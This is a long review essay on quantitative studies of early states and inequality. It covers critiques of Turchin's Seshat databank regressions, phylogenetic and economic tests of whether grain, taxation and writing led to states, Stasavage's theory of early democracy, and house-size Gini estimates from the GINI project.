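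Dynamic regression predicts the next century from the present one, but this does not remove the difficulty, because a disposition to cooperate can last for many centuries. Suppose that cohesion alone makes polities grow:

next century's scale = 0.9 × scale now + cohesion

Suppose also that the amount of warfare always equals cohesion. Two areas both have a scale of 5 in 300 CE, but cohesion is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second. By 400 CE, scale has risen to 5.5 in the first area and is still 5 in the second. A regression that includes scale and warfare but not cohesion will attribute the whole difference to warfare, even though warfare had no effect.

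Turchin can't add the missing variable, cooperation, because, as Galor points out, Turchin's analysis has no direct measure of it and infers it from outcomes such as centralisation and territory. Galor thinks that only a natural experiment, in which war struck societies regardless of how cohesive they were, could identify war's effect.

This is a serious objection to the claim that war made people cooperate, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that iron and cavalry enlarged states, because farming societies did not invent riding, and in the 2021 study a polity's size and organisation did not predict its later weapons. Cohesive societies may still have been quicker to adopt cavalry from their neighbours, and no Seshat variable would show whether they were.

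Galor also worries about survivorship bias. Societies that war destroyed left fewer records, so the sample favours those that war strengthened. Seshat's century-by-century lists help because they include polities that were about to lose their territory, though they miss the shortest-lived ones. Conquest is another problem, because an area's score for size rises when an empire absorbs a small polity there, even though nobody in the defeated polity has learned to cooperate. One work that Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed proposes a statistical correction for survivorship bias in Seshat.

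Copying between societies creates a separate difficulty, which Turchin handles with terms for neighbours and for related languages. Miranda and Freeman give formulas nearly identical to his. Each other area's value in the previous century counts with this weight:

weight = e^(−distance ÷ 1,100 km)

An area 1,100 kilometres away therefore counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one 2,200 kilometres away for 14 per cent. The language weight is 1 if two polities share a language, 0.25 if they share only a language family, and 0 otherwise.

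These terms can account for much of the borrowing, but they are crude. Distance in kilometres, for example, doesn't distinguish a desert from a navigable sea. The terms also don't make the areas independent. In 100 CE Rome held Latium, the Paris Basin and Upper Egypt, so the entries for those three areas describe the same state.

Duplication makes results look more certain than they are. As a rough guide, suppose every independent case entered a regression three times. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each coefficient, would be too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. A reported P value of one in a million should then be about one in two hundred, and a reported 0.05 about 0.26. Nobody knows how much duplication remains after the controls. With this much, the iron-cavalry result could remain significant, but the link between farm yields and social scale, which only just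 passed the usual significance test, probably would not.

The team's remaining defence is that equations fitted to nine world regions also predict the tenth. This test cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it. In the invented example, warfare would predict growth just as well in a new region, as long as cohesion drove both there too.

### The Inca empire

The Inca empire is a difficult case for both the theory and the coding. In a worked example, the 2022 equation gave a resting level of about 160,000 people for an area with neither iron nor cavalry, but the empire had several million. Most of its expansion took place in about a century. Because Seshat records data at century marks, the expansion appears in only one or two steps, too few to show which changes led to which.

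Scheidel notes that Turchin acknowledges that his analysis misses causes that work over shorter periods. He regards the Incas as the kind of case where conventional historians and complexity scientists need each other.

According to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, Steven Wernke used the Inca case in 2022 to question how Seshat represents sovereignty. He called Inca sovereignty "fragile" in his title. If local lords obeyed only some of the time, a map overstates the area the emperor controlled, and a single entry for the whole empire hides the difference between a tightly governed valley and a loosely allied one.

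By 1000 CE the densely populated farming regions of Eurasia had iron weapons, so much of the evidence on how large a long-established farming society could grow without them comes from the Americas. Because there are so few comparable cases, a big exception matters more.

### Do other methods find the same patterns?

Miranda and Freeman, then both at Utah State University, checked a different Seshat result, that societies fall along a single line from simple to complex. They used the same 51 variables as earlier Seshat studies and kept the 271 polities for which coders had filled in at least three-quarters of the variables. They corrected typing errors in the data, filled the gaps with a neural network and applied a clustering algorithm, which sorts cases into groups that are not defined in advance.

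The societies fit best into two broad types, or into five smaller groups within those types. Most societies that left the simpler type never went back. They usually passed through an intermediate group, where they spent only 200 to 500 years. To test whether the groups were real, Miranda and Freeman scored each polity from −1 to 1 on how much closer it lay to its own group than to the others. The average score was 0.18. They then clustered 540 tables of random numbers, and only 3.9 per cent scored higher.

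That test rules out pure noise, but it doesn't show that there are distinct types. The columns in the random tables were independent of each other, whereas large societies tend to have writing, money and officials together. So a smooth gradient from small to large societies might also have passed the test.

Miranda and Freeman's re-analysis partly supports the single line. Statistically, the line is a principal component, a weighted sum that captures as much of the variation in several measures as one number can. Turchin puts the share at 79 per cent in his 2025 book. Miranda and Freeman got 68 per cent from nine measures, and a second component captured another 13 per cent, slightly more than the 11 per cent that an average measure would account for. Currie, Turchin and colleagues had already defended the single line against statistical critics in *Reply to Tosh et al* (2018), arguing that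 the second component in an earlier study separated mobile foragers from farmers and had little to do with complex organisation. The size of Miranda and Freeman's second component seems to depend partly on how analysts fill gaps in the data, since they could not fully reproduce the original method.

The method was independent of Turchin's, but both analyses used Seshat data, so a mistaken entry would distort both. The comparison with Peter Peregrine's 2018 study is a better check because he used another dataset, the *Atlas of Cultural Evolution*. He too found two broad groups, and when he plotted scale against technology, his polities followed almost the same curve. But Peregrine also co-authored the 2022 Seshat study, and both datasets draw on much of the same archaeology, so the agreement is reassuring but not fully independent evidence. It also concerns which features occur together, and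 none of this work tests whether weapons caused states to grow.

Polities with similar complexity scores can differ in how centralised they were. The Papal States and the Ottoman Empire score 2.6 and 3.0, on a scale where early Cahokia in North America scores −2.6. But the Ottoman Empire was a unitary state throughout, while the Papal States alternated between strong central rule and a loose association of cities. The neural network filled in missing values for the degree of centralisation partly from each polity's size, so anyone who used those values to test whether large states were more centralised would find a link that the network had helped to create.

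### The 2026 exchange

In *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Turchin (2025) brought together two decades of this work. He argues that researchers can now choose between rival theories of how large societies arose, and that the evidence favours explanations based on competition between societies. In June 2026 the journal *Cliodynamics* published a forum on the book, with essays by Gary Feinman, Nikolay Kradin and Scheidel. Galor's article appeared in the same issue.

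Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos are only partly right to describe the responses from archaeology, economics and state-origins theory as criticism from outside the group that built Seshat. Feinman and Kradin co-authored the 2022 regression study, and Scheidel had written a paper with Turchin on Roman coin hoards, so their doubts are harder to dismiss as hostility to quantitative methods.

Feinman, an archaeologist, calls the project a landmark but objects to its proxies for governance and inequality. He thinks they may hide differences between regions and periods in how widely people shared power and wealth. His objection concerns the databank's main limitation for studying power, which better statistics cannot fix because the coders did not record the necessary information.

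Kradin's essay, *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory*, compares Turchin's conclusions with other databases, especially the University of Pittsburgh's Chiefdom Datasets Project. Kradin also questions the rule that a polity needs a bureaucracy to count as a state. Steppe nomads organised their armies in tens, hundreds and thousands, so a ruler could command a huge force with few clerks. A definition based on bureaucracy might exclude such a ruler's empire. Kradin still concludes that the data, despite their problems, support the view that states formed by several routes.

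Scheidel says little about the book's findings and mostly asks why historians ignore them. Of the twenty most recent works to cite Turchin's 2003 book, he found only one on a conventional historical subject, Byzantium. He had once commissioned a survey of such research for *Historia*, an ancient-history journal, hoping to connect historians with it. The survey was cited sixteen times, and at least nine of those citations came from its own authors, Turchin, Whitehouse's team or articles in *Cliodynamics*. Scheidel blames both sides. Historians tell him "we don't do this", while Turchin and his colleagues publish in science journals or for the general public and make little effort to reach historians.

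Turchin does not appear to have answered the reviewers. Neither the journal's issue nor *Search Publications*, the list on his website, contains a reply as of mid-November 2026. A chapter he posted in February, before the forum, restates the book's results and reports "substantial empirical support" for its theory. A May preprint by Sandeford, Turchin, Hamilton and colleagues is more relevant to Galor's complaint about cooperation. They treat a society as a network of people spread over land, and predict that territory grows with population to the power 5/6 and institutional complexity with population to the power 1/6, so a polity with ten times the people should have about 6.8 times the land and 1.5 times the complexity. Data on hundreds of polities fit the prediction. The researchers take this fit as evidence that institutions hold large societies together, but they still infer cooperation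 from size and institutions, which is what Galor objected to.

### One databank, one author and the historians

Of the 127 works in the November 2026 review by Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 38 (29.9 per cent) engage with the Seshat databank. A serious flaw in Seshat would most directly affect the 16 that use its data or design their tests around them. Another 14 describe the databank and its tools, and eight discuss or criticise it. Turchin wrote or co-wrote 44 of the 127 works (34.6 per cent) and is the sole or first author of 32.

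The reviewers' search method may have raised both shares. They searched for Seshat by name, ran one query for Turchin as an author and went through every issue of *Cliodynamics*, which supplied 38 of the 127 works. Their percentages describe the research programme associated with these names, and quantitative history as a whole is much wider. Within the programme, though, the dependence is real and is heaviest in the studies of social complexity, which include the tests of weapons and state size.

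Scholars outside the programme have raised objections that reanalysing the same data cannot settle. The ancient historian Olivier Hekster argues that coincidence and the scale of analysis limit any search for regularities. John Baines, an Egyptologist who has also written with the Seshat team, warns that comparison without local context can obscure as much as it reveals. David Lempert doubts that researchers can measure the main variables consistently enough. Scheidel reports Turchin's reply that societies can be unique in many ways and still share features worth comparing.

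That answer is reasonable for iron weapons, which specialists can identify in much the same way in Gaul and in China. It is weaker for words such as "bureaucrat" or "state", where coders have to decide whether two different arrangements count as the same thing. Specialists in each society are best placed to catch bad decisions of this kind. Seshat employs them as checkers, but few other historians read the resulting studies.

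## Cross-cultural comparisons of grain, taxation and writing

Seshat covers a few dozen places over thousands of years. Anthropologists more often compare hundreds of societies that ethnographers described only once, mostly in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Researchers have used both kinds of data to ask whether the first states depended on surplus food, crops that were easy to tax, or a means of keeping records.

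The first states appeared about 4,000 years after farming spread, according to Opie and Atkinson in *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*. This delay is a problem for the old theory that surplus food gave rise to states. Some scholars therefore think that only intensive farming, with irrigation or fertiliser, produced enough food to run a state.

The anthropologist James Scott thought the type of crop mattered more than the amount. Cereals grow above ground, ripen at a predictable time and keep for years, so a tax collector knows when to come and can see what there is to take. Scott compared the earliest states to protection rackets, saying that these states forced people to grow grain and then lived off it. In his account, officials needed writing to record what each household owed and had paid.

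### A language tree of 868 cultures

Related societies complicate any comparison of this kind. If ten peoples with a common ancestor all grow grain and have states, the ten cases may go back to a single event. Opie and Atkinson (2025) addressed this problem in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation* by placing 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages. Linguists disagree about the older branches, so Opie and Atkinson ran their tests on 1,000 versions of the tree. They counted a society as a state if it had at least three levels of authority above the local community.

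Their model follows two yes-or-no traits at a time, such as grain and statehood. A society can have neither, one or both, and the model estimates how readily societies move from each condition to another. If societies with grain become states much more readily than societies without it, grain probably came first. Opie and Atkinson also fitted a version in which the two traits change independently. They measured how much better the linked version fits the data with a log Bayes factor, where a value above 2 is positive evidence of a link, 5 to 10 is strong and above 10 is very strong.

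| Traits | Log Bayes factor | Estimated order |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive farming and states | 53.56 | Intensive farmers formed states twice as fast as others, but states took up intensive farming six times as fast as non-states |
| Writing and states | 48.40 | Each made the other more likely, and states that had writing never lost it |
| Grain and states | 22.59 | States arose only where people already grew grain |
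| Taxation and writing | 19.90 | Writing arose only where rulers already levied taxes |
| Grain and taxation | 3.38 | Taxation arose only where people already grew grain |

Intensive farming was therefore at least as likely to be a result of states as a cause of them. Opie and Atkinson cite similar work on Pacific societies, which found that political hierarchy and intensive farming also encouraged each other. They also found that states gave up roots, fruit and vegetables as their main crops nine times as fast as non-states did, as we would expect if rulers preferred crops they could tax.

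Growing grain was far from sufficient for a state to form. Of the 462 societies that mainly grew grain, 76 were states (16 per cent), compared with 14 of the 376 that relied on something else (4 per cent). In a simple count, intensive farming is more strongly associated with states than grain is, since 29 per cent of the societies that practised it were states, compared with 4 per cent of the others. The conclusion that grain came first and intensive farming often came later depends entirely on the order of events that the model reconstructs.

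The fourteen states without grain are a good test of that reconstruction. Ten relied on roots or tubers, and most were small states in tropical Africa. The model assigns a rate of zero to states arising without grain, so it can explain these fourteen only if they or their ancestors grew grain when they became states and later gave it up. That may be true of a few, but it seems unlikely for all of them. When Opie and Atkinson looked only at the 241 societies of the Atlantic–Congo language family, to which most of the fourteen belong, they found no link between grain and states. They suspect that the environment made grain less rewarding for rulers in that part of Africa.

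The evidence on taxes is thinner, with usable records for only 83 societies. Half of those that mainly grew grain paid taxes, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Opie and Atkinson reran the analysis on the assumption that taxation arose only after each of the ten largest language families had begun to split up, while leaving open whether the earliest speakers grew grain. The evidence for a link between grain and taxation then dropped to 1.41, which is weak on their scale. In a similar check, the evidence for a link between taxation and writing fell to 9.15 but remained strong.

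Opie and Atkinson warn that a causal reading depends on their model's assumptions. The model assumes that societies mostly inherit traits along with their languages. It leaves out the environment and does not explicitly include copying between neighbours. But they say that earlier simulations found such methods reliable at realistic levels of copying, and that a society that copies grain growing from a neighbour and then becomes a state still provides evidence about which came first.

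In *Bayesian phylogenetic analyses cannot be used to test hypotheses about the evolution*, a critique of the study, Turchin argues that the method cannot identify the causes of state formation in the past 10,000 years, and that Opie and Atkinson's conclusions are therefore unwarranted. They do not appear to have published a reply.

Some of Turchin's doubt is justified. Ethnographers observed these societies thousands of years after the first states formed, so the model has to infer all the earlier steps from where the societies ended up. Many peoples acquired states, writing and taxes through conquest, which has little to do with the language their ancestors spoke. Results also vary with the method. In a doctoral dissertation, Ringen used a different phylogenetic technique and found that more intensive food production led the growth of complexity. But Turchin goes too far if he means that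 the tree provides no evidence at all. A reconstructed order of events can count for or against a theory even if it cannot prove one, and the finding that grain came first would be stronger evidence if a method that does not use language trees also produced it.

### Why a granary is easier to rob than a field of cassava

The economists Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2020), in *The Origin of the State*, reached a similar conclusion about grain in a different way. They argue that a state's emergence depended on what they call appropriability, meaning whether someone else could take the food, and that a surplus was neither necessary nor sufficient.

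In an invented village, 100 families grow cassava, a root they can harvest all year. Each family eats one unit of food a year, and the village grows 120 units, so it has a surplus of 20. The families dig up what they need every few days and leave the rest in the ground. A tax collector who searches their houses will find about three days' food, which is less than one unit for the whole village. He also can't easily carry much cassava to a distant capital, because it rots soon after harvest and roots and tubers are about 70 per cent water.

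Now suppose that 100 families grow wheat and harvest exactly 100 units, with no surplus. They have to gather the wheat within a few weeks and store it for the year. The collector arrives after the harvest and takes a tenth. The village can no longer feed everyone, so its population falls, but the harvest falls more slowly because each remaining family has more land. If the harvest is ten times the square root of the number of families, the village settles at 81 families who grow 90 units, eat 81 and hand over 9. Those 9 units can support nine families of soldiers and officials. The village produces this surplus only because it is taxed.

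The example also shows why farmers might avoid grain. If a collector or a bandit takes a tenth of the wheat and none of the cassava, wheat has to yield at least 11 per cent more than cassava for a farmer to be better off planting it. Mayshar and colleagues therefore expected states to form where cereals had a large advantage over roots, not simply where the land was good. In their formal model, farmers may even do better under a selfish ruler than with no ruler, because he keeps bandits away and commits to a fixed tax rate. The state survives only if taxes cover the cost of that protection.

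To test the theory, Mayshar and colleagues started with the *Ethnographic Atlas*, which describes more than 1,200 societies and is also the source of Opie and Atkinson's data. It ranks political hierarchy on five levels, from no authority above the local community, through small and large chiefdoms, to small and large states. Rulers may have made people grow grain, so comparing hierarchy with the crops people grew wouldn't show which influenced the other. The researchers therefore used modern estimates of how many calories cereals and roots could produce on each society's land without irrigation. Rulers couldn't change the soil or the rainfall, so any link between these estimates and hierarchy should reflect the effect of crops on politics.

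Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced these estimates in *The Origin of the State*, a replication of the study. In the plain comparison, societies that grow cereals have 0.7 more levels of hierarchy on average. The estimate from natural advantage is 1.2 levels, which is more than the difference between a large chiefdom and a small state. It falls to 0.9 when the comparison is within continents. Land productivity had no detectable effect once the analysis accounted for cereals.

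The result for cereals often weakened when the replicators made other reasonable choices. When they capped the most extreme 3 per cent of values for the cereal advantage, the main estimate fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. When they left out societies with no recorded main crop, the estimate for cereals was no longer significant in several versions of the analysis, and in one of them dependence on farming of any kind predicted more hierarchy. In one version with controls for climate, productive land predicted hierarchy and cereals did not, the reverse of the original finding.

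Cook and colleagues checked only the analysis of the *Ethnographic Atlas*, but Mayshar and colleagues also used three other datasets. One covers the territories of 159 present-day countries at fifty-year intervals. After 1492, maize, potatoes and cassava reached the Old World, and wheat and rice reached the Americas, which changed what each territory could grow. Hierarchy increased where the exchange raised the advantage of cereals over roots, but not where it only made the land more productive. Another dataset counts dated archaeological sites from before and after the start of farming. After farming began, traces of complex societies became more common only in areas where the first crops were probably cereals. These before-and-after tests are better evidence than the *Atlas* analysis, because fixed differences between places cannot explain changes within them.

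None of this establishes that taxation explains the link between grain and hierarchy. Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that stored grain might have led to hierarchy in other ways. A community with a shared granary may need someone to manage it. Grain is also easy to transport, which encourages trade and gives merchants a reason to want roads and courts.

### Grain in the Seshat data

The 2022 Seshat regressions found no such effect of grain, but both results can be right. Mayshar and colleagues studied why some places developed hierarchies and others did not, whereas the regressions tested whether a polity that grew grain became larger over the next century than one of the same size that grew roots. If grain mattered mainly for the first step from chiefdom to state, it would have little effect on the later growth of kingdoms into empires, which makes up much of the Seshat record.

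The regressions also include military technology. If rulers used grain taxes to pay for armour and walls, growth that ultimately depended on grain would appear in the results as an effect of armour and walls. And 84 per cent of the states in Opie and Atkinson's data relied on grain, so a databank weighted towards complex, settled societies probably has few large root-growing polities to compare. If nearly all the polities relied on grain, it can't explain much of the difference between them, even if it was essential.

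Another possibility, raised in the essay *The Origins of States*, is that grain did not cause states to form. The essay describes how David Schönholzer and Pieter François, one of Seshat's founders, tested the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's 1970 proposal that states form where good land is surrounded by poor land, because people who lose a fight over the good land have nowhere else to go. They measured this "circumscription" as the difference between a place's farming potential and the average of its surroundings. The Nile valley scores high, for example, while the American Midwest scores low. High scores were associated with early states.

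Circumscribed societies were also more likely to have public goods, such as irrigation systems, roads or food stores, before they had states. Of these societies, 76 per cent had them, compared with 20 per cent of the societies used for comparison. According to the essay, grain may seem to produce states only because people in hemmed-in valleys built both granaries and states. This is a fair warning, but the evidence doesn't separate the two explanations, because a food store is both a public good and what a tax collector would look for.

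### States as a way to cooperate

Heldring's *Historical Government* (2025) divides theories of the state into two groups. In extractive theories, powerful people set up the state to take from the weak. In cooperative theories, people set it up to solve problems they could not solve alone. The difference matters for the concentration of power because a state founded cooperatively may begin with more limits on its officials than one founded to extract.

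Schönholzer and François found some support in the order of events for the view that states arose through cooperation. In every region with an early state, public goods appeared before the state did, and trade did in all but two. Hereditary rank generally appeared alongside the state or after it. Organised warfare usually came before the state too, as Turchin's theory requires, but in Egypt and on the Kachi Plain in present-day Pakistan the signs of conflict appear only after it. However, an early canal may reflect either cooperation or forced labour, and archaeologists can date a canal more easily than they can find out who ordered it.

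A study of Mesopotamia by Robert Allen, Mattia Bertazzini and Leander Heldring comes closer to a natural experiment. When a river shifted its course, farmers who had relied on it suddenly needed long canals, which no single settlement could build. Heldring said in an interview with the American Economic Association that states were more likely to form in these places, and the researchers think that small settlements joined together to build the canals. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation between canals and states, because people did not choose where the river moved. It is also compatible with the 2022 regressions, in which irrigation did not predict the size of states, since a need for canals could create a local government without making it grow into an empire.

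Early states arose in different ways and took different forms. Using Seshat data, Heldring found that some of the polities scholars usually list as the first states had no single person in charge, no bureaucrats and no monopoly of force, while others resembled what we now think of as a state. Several societies that scholars leave off the list were organised in much the same way as those on it. Coding every society as "state" or "not a state" hides these differences, so a study that does this and finds that grain led to states does not show that grain led to rule by a single person.

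### What writing did for the first administrators

People in Mesopotamia kept accounts long before they could write. They used clay tokens to stand for quantities of goods, then sealed the tokens inside clay balls, and later pressed number signs into flat tablets. Around 3300 BCE, administrators in Uruk, by far the largest city in the region, developed a script for listing people and resources and combining many transactions in one document. Most of the several thousand early tablets from Uruk are administrative.

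Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Writing and the State*, tracked 32 polities in Mesopotamia and western Iran at fifty-year intervals before and after this invention. Polities that adopted the script had more and larger government buildings. Their seals more often showed scenes of administration or a "priest-king", which the researchers take as signs of a bureaucracy with several levels. The results were much the same when the researchers compared writing in one period with government in the next. City walls and metal weapons were linked to the earlier number tablets but not to true writing. Writing therefore seems to have been associated more with better administration than with greater force.

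The script spread to polities governed by religious elites, and not to those in the north where leaders relied on their kin. Neither a polity's size nor its distance from Uruk explains adoption. Benati and colleagues suggest that the southern temples employed large numbers of unrelated people, who needed written obligations because they could not count on family ones. The temples may have been responsible for both the script and the buildings, which makes the effect of writing harder to isolate. When the researchers controlled for religious rule, the link between writing and most of their measures of government disappeared, although the link between writing and seals survived.

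According to Benati and colleagues, few people in early Mesopotamia could read and fewer could write. The palace employed the scribes and probably paid for their training, so control over writing was quite narrow at first. It widened after 2000 BCE, when merchants and other people outside the elite took up writing and kept private archives.

### Thresholds of scale and information

If large polities cannot work without records, their growth should slow until their records improve. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020) looked for this pattern in Seshat in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. They took the nine measures of complexity from earlier studies and ranked polities on the main component, which rises with all nine. They then examined a second component, which rises when a polity's writing, texts and money are more developed than its overall complexity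 would suggest, and falls when its population, territory and capital city are larger than that complexity would suggest.

The average of the second component falls, rises and falls again as complexity increases. Shin and colleagues interpret this as three phases. Small polities mostly grow in size until the Scale Threshold, where growth gives way to improvements in writing, money and record-keeping. Beyond the Information Threshold, polities mostly grow in size again. Upper Egypt around 3600 BCE, the Paris Basin around 400 BCE and Iceland around 1000 CE were near the Scale Threshold. Upper Egypt was near the Information Threshold in about 2100 BCE.

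Almost every area in Africa and Eurasia went through the middle phase, but areas in the Americas did not follow the pattern consistently. Shin and colleagues think this may help explain why political development in the two hemispheres diverged. The Incas ruled millions of people without writing, so a script was not essential for governing a large population.

The pattern suggests thresholds, but less strongly than their names imply. The second component accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation in the data, about half of what an average single measure would. The last phase may also result partly from the scoring, because a polity that has all the kinds of writing and texts Seshat counts cannot score any higher on them, while its population can keep growing. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that such a ceiling could explain why the most complex polities look so similar. An average curve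 also cannot show that better records allowed a polity to grow, since the demands of a growing state might equally have led to better records.

Miranda and Freeman claim that societies fall into two broad types. Shin and colleagues found the same two clusters in the Seshat scores, but concluded that they were probably an artefact of combining areas whose records begin at different dates and levels of complexity.

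### Bureaucracy and consent

Rulers who know more about their people may have less need for their consent. The political scientist David Stasavage develops this argument in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*. He uses "early democracy" for systems in which rulers had to obtain consent from a council or assembly. In a 2021 interview with Democracy Paradox, *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline*, he said such systems arose independently in many societies, including among the Huron of North America.

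The argument starts from a ruler's lack of information. A Cato Institute review of the book lists three difficulties for a ruler without a bureaucracy: he does not know what people produce, he has trouble collecting taxes, and people may leave if he asks for too much. In an invented example, villagers leave if they would keep less than 80 units of their harvest after tax. A quarter of the villages harvest 110 units and the rest harvest 90. A ruler who cannot tell them apart collects the most by taking 10 units from each. If he asked for 30, three-quarters of the villages would empty and his average per village would fall to 7.5. A ruler with surveyors can take 30 from the richer villages and 10 from the others, for an average of 15.

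A ruler without surveyors can learn something about the harvest from villagers' representatives. They know how large it was, and may admit it in return for a say in how much he taxes and how he spends the revenue. Once his officials can measure the fields themselves, he has less reason to bargain.

Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), in *Origins of Early Democracy*, tested part of this theory with the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 societies that anthropologists selected to limit overlap between related cultures. They reasoned that rulers would find output harder to judge where the land's suitability for farming varied more from place to place. They found that councils were more likely in such places, as the theory predicts. An advantage of this test is that the variation in land is natural rather than created by rulers, but uneven land might encourage councils for other reasons, such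 as making it easier for people to hide or to resist an army.

The evidence on revenue is more striking but less conclusive. Stasavage's estimates, reported in a review in Diplomacy & Commerce, are that rulers collected about 10 per cent of yearly output in Song China, 7 per cent under the Abbasid caliphs and barely 1 per cent in medieval Europe. China and the caliphate had strong bureaucracies, while European rulers had to summon assemblies. The figures fit the theory, though assemblies may also have kept taxes low by refusing to pay more. A ruler with his own mines or trade routes could also do without an assembly, even if he had no bureaucracy.

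Writing is less clearly tied to concentrated power than bureaucracy is. Richardson (2023), in *Review of The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, summarises Stasavage's view that technology tends to undermine early democracy, and that writing can help a few people control the many when they monopolise it. His examples are the Third Dynasty of Ur in Mesopotamia and China, where the standard script of the third century BCE strengthened the bureaucracy and let officials communicate over great distances. But in 2021 work reported by Benati and colleagues, Stasavage found that societies with writing in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample were just as likely to have councils as societies without it. The same work linked writing to the presence of states, bureaucrats and formal taxes.

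That result is hard to reconcile with Opie and Atkinson's broader claim, in their article for general readers, that small elites used writing to maintain extreme hierarchies. Their data record how many levels of authority a society had, not whether a council could refuse the ruler. The absence of a link suggests that a society can adopt writing without losing its councils. It does not rule out a stronger effect in early Mesopotamia, because most of the societies in the sample date from 1800 to 1950, long after writing had spread beyond palaces and temples.

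Stasavage thinks the form of government depended on the order in which institutions arrived. Rulers who already had a bureaucracy, as in China, seldom had to create assemblies later, whereas a strong state could develop alongside established assemblies, as in England, without becoming an autocracy. This explains why the same administrative techniques accompanied such different governments, but it relies on comparing a few long histories, and many early democracies disappeared as states became stronger.

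## Wealth gaps measured from ancient houses

Councils, taxes and scribes are evidence of how people governed, but they are a poor measure of wealth gaps between households. Most past societies left no records of property, so archaeologists compare the sizes of houses. In April 2025 *PNAS* published a group of studies from the Global Dynamics of Inequality (GINI) project, which has gathered measurements of about 53,000 residential buildings. *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate Gini coefficient for each of 1,173 sites, based on 47,019 houses that span more than 10,000 years. Every site has at least five houses from about the same time.

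The team used whatever data its regional specialists knew of and could obtain, so coverage is uneven. Britain has 174 sites, while all of Africa has 14.

### What a house can and cannot show

Floor area depends on climate, building materials and ideas about privacy as well as on wealth. The project reduces this problem by comparing houses within a single settlement, where people built under much the same conditions. *Introducing the Special Feature on housing differences and inequality* (Kohler, Bogaard and Ortman, 2025) also compares some results with written records. Inscriptions from the Greek island of Delos give a Gini coefficient for wealth of 0.51, and the houses give 0.54. For Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, Spanish colonial documents give a coefficient of 0.8 for income, and the houses, including the royal palaces, give 0.75. The figures match closely, but both places were well-documented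 towns, and nobody can run the same check on a prehistoric village.

Houses probably track income better than accumulated wealth. Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, found that larger houses used a smaller share of their floor area for storage. If rich families had simply stored more grain and goods, that share should have held steady. They infer that these families turned their surplus into things that take up little room, such as coins, precious objects, and debts and favours owed to them, none of which appear in a floor plan.

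House size does not record ownership either. The hamlet in the earlier example had five houses of 40, 40, 60, 80 and 180 square metres, and a Gini coefficient of 0.32. If the family in the largest house also owned the two smallest and rented them out, the five families would own 0, 0, 60, 80 and 260 square metres. The coefficient for ownership would then be 0.60, although an archaeologist would find the same five houses.

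The poorest people are often missing as well. Many servants lived in their employers' houses, so their living space counts towards the size of a rich household. The project tried to record slavery but dropped the variable because too many values were missing. Some of the rich are missing too, because they profited from a settlement but lived elsewhere. In *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) count six levels of settlement in Roman Britain with Rome at the top, but the data don't include Rome.

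Most of these gaps in the data make a society look more equal than it was. But palaces survive better than huts and attract more excavators, which can make a society look less equal. On balance, the coefficients are best treated as minimum estimates of wealth inequality. They may also understate how much inequality grew, since money and renting became more common over time.

### A delay of more than a thousand years

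Farming began at different times in different places, so Kohler's team dated each site by the number of years before or after cultivation became common in its area. The averages rise slowly:

| Time since farming became common | Sites | Average Gini | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or no farming | 121 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0 to 1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
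| 3,000 to 4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

For the first 1,500 years, farmers' houses were hardly more unequal than those of people who did not farm. Inequality rose most in the next period. Differences between sites, measured by the standard deviation, also grew, so some settlements remained fairly equal long after others had become very unequal.

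*New study reveals wealth inequality's deep roots in human prehistory*, Washington State University's press release about the study, dates the start of wealth inequality's influence on societies to more than 10,000 years ago. That is too early for the lasting increase in inequality. Cultivation was common by about 8000 BCE in northern Mesopotamia, one of the first farming regions, so a delay of 1,500 years would put the increase there at around 6500 BCE. The increase came much later elsewhere.

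The mix of places behind the averages changes over time. Central Mexico supplies about a third of the sites in the third row of the table, and Britain about two-thirds of those in the fourth, so some of the change from row to row could be a difference between regions. But other work supports the delay. Kerig and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the neolithic transitions*, looked at a series of regions separately and found no major change in house inequality before or after new methods of cultivation and animal husbandry became widespread.

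Nearly all of the later increase took place in settlements that belonged to a hierarchy, in which villages were subordinate to towns and towns to a capital. The coefficient stayed at about 0.25 in small settlements outside any hierarchy, with or without farming. Kohler and colleagues estimate that in the several thousand years between the spread of farming and the rise of large empires, settlements at the top of a hierarchy had coefficients about 0.10 higher than those at the bottom. The difference tended to grow, and reached about 0.18 in Europe.

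The three strongest positive predictors of inequality in the team's worldwide regression are settlement rank, scarcity of land and horse riding. The full regression accounts for about a third of the variation between sites. Population growth probably contributed to both settlement rank and land scarcity, since more people needed more land and formed larger settlement systems. Kohler and his co-authors suggest that families who moved to a central town left behind the neighbours who had expected them to share, though floor plans cannot confirm this.

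### When land became scarcer than labour

In *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the delay. They call an economy labour-limited when an extra worker would add more to output than extra land, and land-limited when the reverse is true. Land-limited economies should be more unequal, because parents can leave their children fields and animals but not their own ability to work. The team classes slaves with land as property, so "labour" here means free labour.

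Ox-drawn ploughs can move an economy from the first type to the second. In a hypothetical village, 20 families have 100 hectares of good land. Each family can farm only 2 hectares by hand, at 1.5 tonnes per hectare, so it harvests 3 tonnes and 60 hectares lie unused. An extra hectare is worth nothing because nobody has time to farm it, while an extra family adds 3 tonnes. Nobody can get rich by owning land, and neighbours won't work for less than the 3 tonnes they could grow for themselves.

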